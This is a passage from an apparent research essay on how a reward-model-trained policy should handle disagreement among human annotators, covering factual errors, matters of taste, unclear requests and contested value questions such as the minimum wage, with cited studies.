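The policy would need an accurate estimate of the split to do this, and current models predict such splits poorly. It would also have to specify whose opinions it was reporting. A split among paid annotators about which reply reads better isn't evidence that economists disagree about employment. A survey of the relevant group would be a better source than the reward model's standard deviation.

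### When to resolve disagreement

Showing every disagreement among annotators would make replies worse. If annotators disagree because some missed an error, the policy should give the correct answer. If the evidence is incomplete, it should state how likely the answer is to be true, not how many annotators believe it. For this reason, Stray and colleagues studied only disputes about values. They asked about support for carbon taxes, not whether the climate is changing.

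The policy rarely needs to mention differences in taste either. Someone asking about necklaces doesn't benefit from hearing that annotators disagreed about how long the answer should be. The policy can follow the user's known preference or choose a sensible default.

If annotators read an unclear request in different ways, the policy can ask what the user meant. Common evaluations may discourage this. Zhang and colleagues found that, for unclear requests, an AI judge gave an average score of 8.48 out of 10 to replies that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to replies that asked for clarification.

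A developer may also settle a disagreement between annotators with a fixed safety rule, as in the example of disciplining a pet. On highly contested or sensitive issues, Halpern and colleagues often prefer a neutral answer or, if necessary, a refusal, and don't want the model to mirror the population's views. They warn that even wording that seems neutral can favour one side.

The minimum-wage question can require more than one of these responses. If annotators 1 and 2 differ about what studies of employment have found, the policy should report the studies and how strong they are. If they differ about whether higher pay is worth the loss of some jobs, the policy should describe both positions.
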